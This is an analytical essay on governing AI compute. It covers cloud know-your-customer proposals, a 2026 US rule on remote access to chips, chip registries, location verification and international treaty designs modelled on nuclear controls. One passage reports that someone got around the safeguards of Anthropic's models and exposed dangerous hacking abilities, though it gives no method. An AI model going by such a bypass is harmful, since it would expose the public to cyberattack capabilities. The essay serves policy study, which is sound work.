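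Microsoft's support is reassuring about costs, but it also shows why regulators need their own experts. Large cloud companies know far more about the technology than a new government unit would, and Egan and Heim warn of regulatory capture. The largest companies also own their chips, so a scheme limited to rentals would cover a start-up that rents 40,000 chips but not Google training models on its own hardware. Egan and Heim are open to including in-house compute, but think this would probably need new legal authority.

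### From Executive Order 14110 to the 2026 rule

US policy initially moved in the direction that Egan and Heim recommended. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, within weeks of their paper. The order required reports from developers and directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

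The department published its proposal in January 2024. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report large training runs. The proposal resembled a two-tier system that Egan and Heim had suggested, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones at the frontier, but it did not cover American customers. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction on AI training but left in place the basis for the identity checks, an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to combat cyberattacks.

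The rental gap remained open until November 2026. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the timing of the new rule to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before, which had raised concern that China could rent the company's chips in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the government asked for comments. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre that will supply "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns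 their customers. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres *in* embargoed countries and mentions a 90-day period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The official text differs on both points. The rule applies to overseas data centres anywhere that serve the customers in question. It took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, and the 90-day period, which ends on 17 February 2027, is for data centres that were already serving such customers and whose operators want to continue.

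### The rule against the proposal

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

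| | Egan and Heim's proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Compute providers, starting with American cloud companies | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Which customers | Anyone above the threshold | Companies based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau or another embargoed country |
| What is counted | Total operations over time | Processing capacity supplied |
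| Level | About the compute used to train GPT-4 | About 760 H100s |
| Main duty | Identify customers, keep records, report high-risk cases | Investigate ownership and obtain a licence |
| Who needs a licence | Entity List organisations above the threshold | All covered customers' data centres, except for commercial recommender systems |
| Work split between sites | Fraud checks and information sharing | Linked data centres count as one |
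| Safety of the model | Possible later condition of access | Not a stated condition |

The new limit is far lower. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, a tenth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed for training. The rule also covers running models, which Egan and Heim left for later work. A model running on 760 chips can serve many users.

Counting capacity solves part of the splitting problem. A developer that moved a 39,000-chip run from one provider to the next would exceed the limit about fifty-fold with each one. If it instead spread the work over more than 50 small data centres, it would have to connect them to train one model, and the rule adds together sites that operate as a unified whole. Separate sites that each run copies of a finished model might not be added together. Morrison Foerster expects operators to consider separating the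 computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule is closer to the ban that Egan and Heim opposed than to the scheme they proposed. It does not prohibit rentals, but it requires a licence for every large Chinese customer, while their paper explicitly declined to extend cloud restrictions beyond the Entity List. They feared that China would respond by relying on its own chips. That is probably less of a short-term worry now than it seemed in 2023, given how few chips Chinese chipmakers can produce. They also feared that American companies would lose business, which a separate provision partly addresses. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but American-headquartered companies are exempt if the required reports are made, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

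The rule is also narrower in some respects. It is not a general KYC scheme, and it would give the government no new information about an American or European developer training a dangerous model. Because it works through exports, it does not appear to cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. Egan and Heim's scheme would have started there.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, may be the hardest part to enforce. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, and a provider may not be able to tell which the customer is doing. Egan and Heim mostly avoided this problem by basing their checks on the amount of compute instead of its purpose.

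They also wanted a specialist unit in the Commerce Department to design the rules with industry. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. Industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as points to contest.

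## From US controls to an international regime

Customer checks cover only rented chips. To find out who holds the rest, Sastry and colleagues suggest an international AI chip registry. Manufacturers would put a unique identifier on every AI chip, and anyone who made, sold or resold one would have to report the transfer. Auditors would compare these records with the chips in data centres and hold somebody liable for any that were missing.

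Nobody has settled how to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is to use the tiny random differences between chips as a fingerprint. A factory might make unregistered "ghost chips", but advanced chips are so hard to produce that only existing manufacturers could realistically make them. Inspectors could catch these manufacturers by monitoring their machines or their purchases of materials.

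Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would miss the chips Huawei makes in China. He also thinks random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, and a simple calculation supports this. If 5% of the chips registered at a large data centre were missing, auditors who looked for 59 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% were missing, they would need to look for about 300. This works only if the auditors choose which chips to check and arrive without much warning.

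A registry would show roughly how much compute each owner has, and therefore the largest training run each could carry out, but not what the chips are doing or who is renting them. It would also miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted as H100 equivalents) to a particular company. Sastry and colleagues also worry that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the information in such records. They would want questions about privacy and exemptions for small users answered before anyone built the registry.

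### Location checks in 2026

At the start of December 2026, no US law required location verification for exported chips, but Congress seemed close to passing such a law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether an exported chip has been diverted. The department could choose among inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These mechanisms differ greatly in strength, since an attestation relies only on the company's word.

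Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal background, but the point looks right, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but it later took a step consistent with his account. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia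 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for government audits (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*).

Part of the check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer without faking its identity. The check does not identify the customer, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if it did all its work for a company in Shanghai.

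Location tracking still covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000, which is under 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

Congress is considering legislation that would reach further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of them. One of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet released the final text.

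### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, a dangerous input that governments have tracked for decades. Mills refine mined ore into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel for power stations or, with more enrichment, material for weapons. Similarly, factories turn materials into chips, which data centres use to train models that may or may not become dangerously capable. The comparison is loose because chips process data, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself.

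Much of nuclear control consists of recording who made the material, where it went and how it was used. Governments combine these records with export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59.

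But chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use the measurements that let them check a country's uranium accounts. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than nuclear material.

Model weights are probably the more serious problem. Anyone with modest expertise can use a published model without having to train it, whereas a published bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium. A regime that monitored every large training run in the world could still fail if somebody leaked the weights of a dangerous model, so it would also need strong cybersecurity and some rule about publishing weights.

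The nuclear regime is a mixed precedent. Governments built it over decades, usually in response to crises, and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The regime shows that countries can keep track of a scarce and dangerous input, but it is less useful as a guide to inspecting data centres.

### A reconstruction of the argument

Could national controls on chips grow into a similar regime? Neither Sastry and colleagues nor Egan and Heim set out a full argument that they could. The version below is a reconstruction from their work and Belfield's, and none of them has endorsed it in this form:

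1. A few states can decide who gets advanced chips.
2. Licences, customer checks and registries supply the visibility that a treaty would need.
3. Other states will join, either because they share the same interest or because they want access to chips.
4. The leverage lasts long enough to build the regime.

If all four hold, national controls could become the basis of an international agreement.

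Belfield comes closest to making this argument. His remark about a "de facto non-proliferation regime" comes from this paper, dated September 2024, more than a year before the United States began approving large sales to China. He wrote that the export controls of October 2022 brought the beginnings of such a regime, then proposed what it might become.

His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with IAEA safeguards. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant. They would begin with a registry, then add random audits and security features on the chips, and finally make access depend on the agency's findings. That last step would be a big change from the US controls, because a country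 could gain access by complying.

### Control over supply

Sastry and colleagues say that a handful of countries can determine who receives compute, "should they wish to do so". Belfield names them as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argued that this control had too many gaps to matter much, since Chinese companies could stockpile chips and train excellent models on those just below the legal limits, and would do so again after each tightening. The gaps were real, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so these five countries control most of the supply of *new* compute.

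The condition about what the governments want looks weaker. In early 2026 the Commerce Department licensed large chip sales to China, and by December Congress was preparing to ban the sale of better chips. A treaty would need five governments to keep the same policy for many years.

### What governments could see

Ansari notes that export controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, or for what. Registries and location checks narrow this gap, and customer checks help with rented chips, but verifying compliance with a treaty that limited training would require information about what the chips were doing.

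*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could prove how their owners were using them. A buyer could show a US regulator that it was meeting the terms of its export licence, and members of an agreement like the NPT could use the same mechanism to check chips outside their borders. This mechanism is the most direct link between national controls and a treaty, because a government could fund it for its own reasons and treaty members could adopt it later.

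Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. He argues that they only need to make tampering detectable, not impossible, which is the standard nuclear inspectors work to. That helps, but the mechanisms would still take years to develop. Until then, a treaty would have to put inspectors inside data centres, which depends much more on trust and politics than on chip design.

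### Who would join

Belfield expects states to join because they fear the effects of an unsafe model trained elsewhere, do not want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules as tax havens do, and want to keep buying chips. Egan and Heim write that the United States could, as a last resort, enforce a customer-check scheme abroad by withholding chip exports. They say diplomacy should come first because the scheme would work best with "goodwill and shared purpose".

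China is the hardest case, because its consent would matter most and the controls are aimed at it. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, partly because China objects to the controls. He replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that if the United States treated chips like fissile material, China might do the same.

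That is possible, but so far China has retaliated and built up its own chip industry. The United States might also struggle to make the offer. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats pressed Donald Trump over export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. If Congress banned Blackwell sales by law, a president would probably have even less to offer China.

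US partners have reasons for doubt too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide set of rules that Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. The framework also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Several allies were in the capped group and objected. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

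This was the closest the United States has come to turning its controls into a global system, and the other countries had no vote in it. The episode is evidence against the version of premise 3 in which Washington writes the rules alone, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement that the members negotiate.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. The department reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more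 widely used model returned on 1 July. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and that was enough for Europe to build Galileo despite decades of alliance. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate. They cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power, and they think nearly everyone else would be unable to train models at the leaders' pace. Most partners therefore could not end their dependence even if they resented it.

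They recommend that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access. A treaty could provide these if it also bound the United States. Ansari describes one technical version, in which a training licence needs approval from a majority of a group of governments, so no single government could switch off everyone else's chips.

In poorer countries, people often worry about being shut out of AI altogether. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found only 30 countries with public cloud regions offering AI chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting freely downloadable models would make poorer countries more dependent and push users towards unmonitored channels. He still supports hardware safeguards and an international body like the IAEA. This is one adviser's view, but it suggests that some countries would accept controls on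 chips if they could keep open models. That bargain would be awkward because the comparison with uranium fails for open weights.

### How long the leverage lasts

Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough to support hardware controls until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. The on-chip mechanisms might not be ready much before then. Institutions may take even longer. By Belfield's count, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections, and an AI agency founded in 2027 that moved at the same pace would have one in 2040.

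Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation is soon outdated and a country has to keep buying. This is a good argument about competition at the frontier but a weaker one about any particular dangerous capability, since old chips keep working and better algorithms let them do more. Using the leverage also weakens it, as Chinese companies' switch to Huawei shows.

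Still, a regime could outlast the leverage that created it. Japan and Germany could probably build nuclear weapons, but they remain in the NPT, presumably because they value other countries' restraint. In an AI regime, the leverage may only need to last until members value each other's restraint in a similar way.

### Treaty proposals

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ on who should run an international regime. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an international council set common rules for chip exports and national agencies issue the licences. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans, though they accept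 that the political will for this does not yet exist.

| | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | US and allies, probably without China | Council under the G7, OECD or UN | US and China |
| Export controls | Against states the agency has not found compliant | National licences and quotas under shared rules | Against non-members |
| Main checks | Registry, random audits, later on-chip features | Limits and licences built into chips | Chip tracking, inspectors in monitored facilities |

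Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, including the last two in the table. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. Only three include export controls on AI chips, although such controls already exist, and only two include customer checks by compute providers. Of the instruments GovAI researchers have studied, the registry appears most often in these treaty proposals.

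The proposals also differ greatly in how much detection they would require. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and allow no more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to reach the ban threshold, but only about 24 days to reach the approval threshold.

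Finding clusters that small would be extremely difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. At the same utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would cross the 10²⁴ limit in about 39 days. Even a site with 10,000 would need more than a year to cross a limit of 10²⁶, the figure Belfield uses for the frontier. The higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but as algorithms improve, it would allow increasingly dangerous models.

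Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits are lowered, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail, while tracking new chips from the factory remains workable. If tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips that were already hidden when a country joined. A registry that the United States and its partners started now would therefore make a later treaty easier to verify, even if they built it only to stop smuggling.
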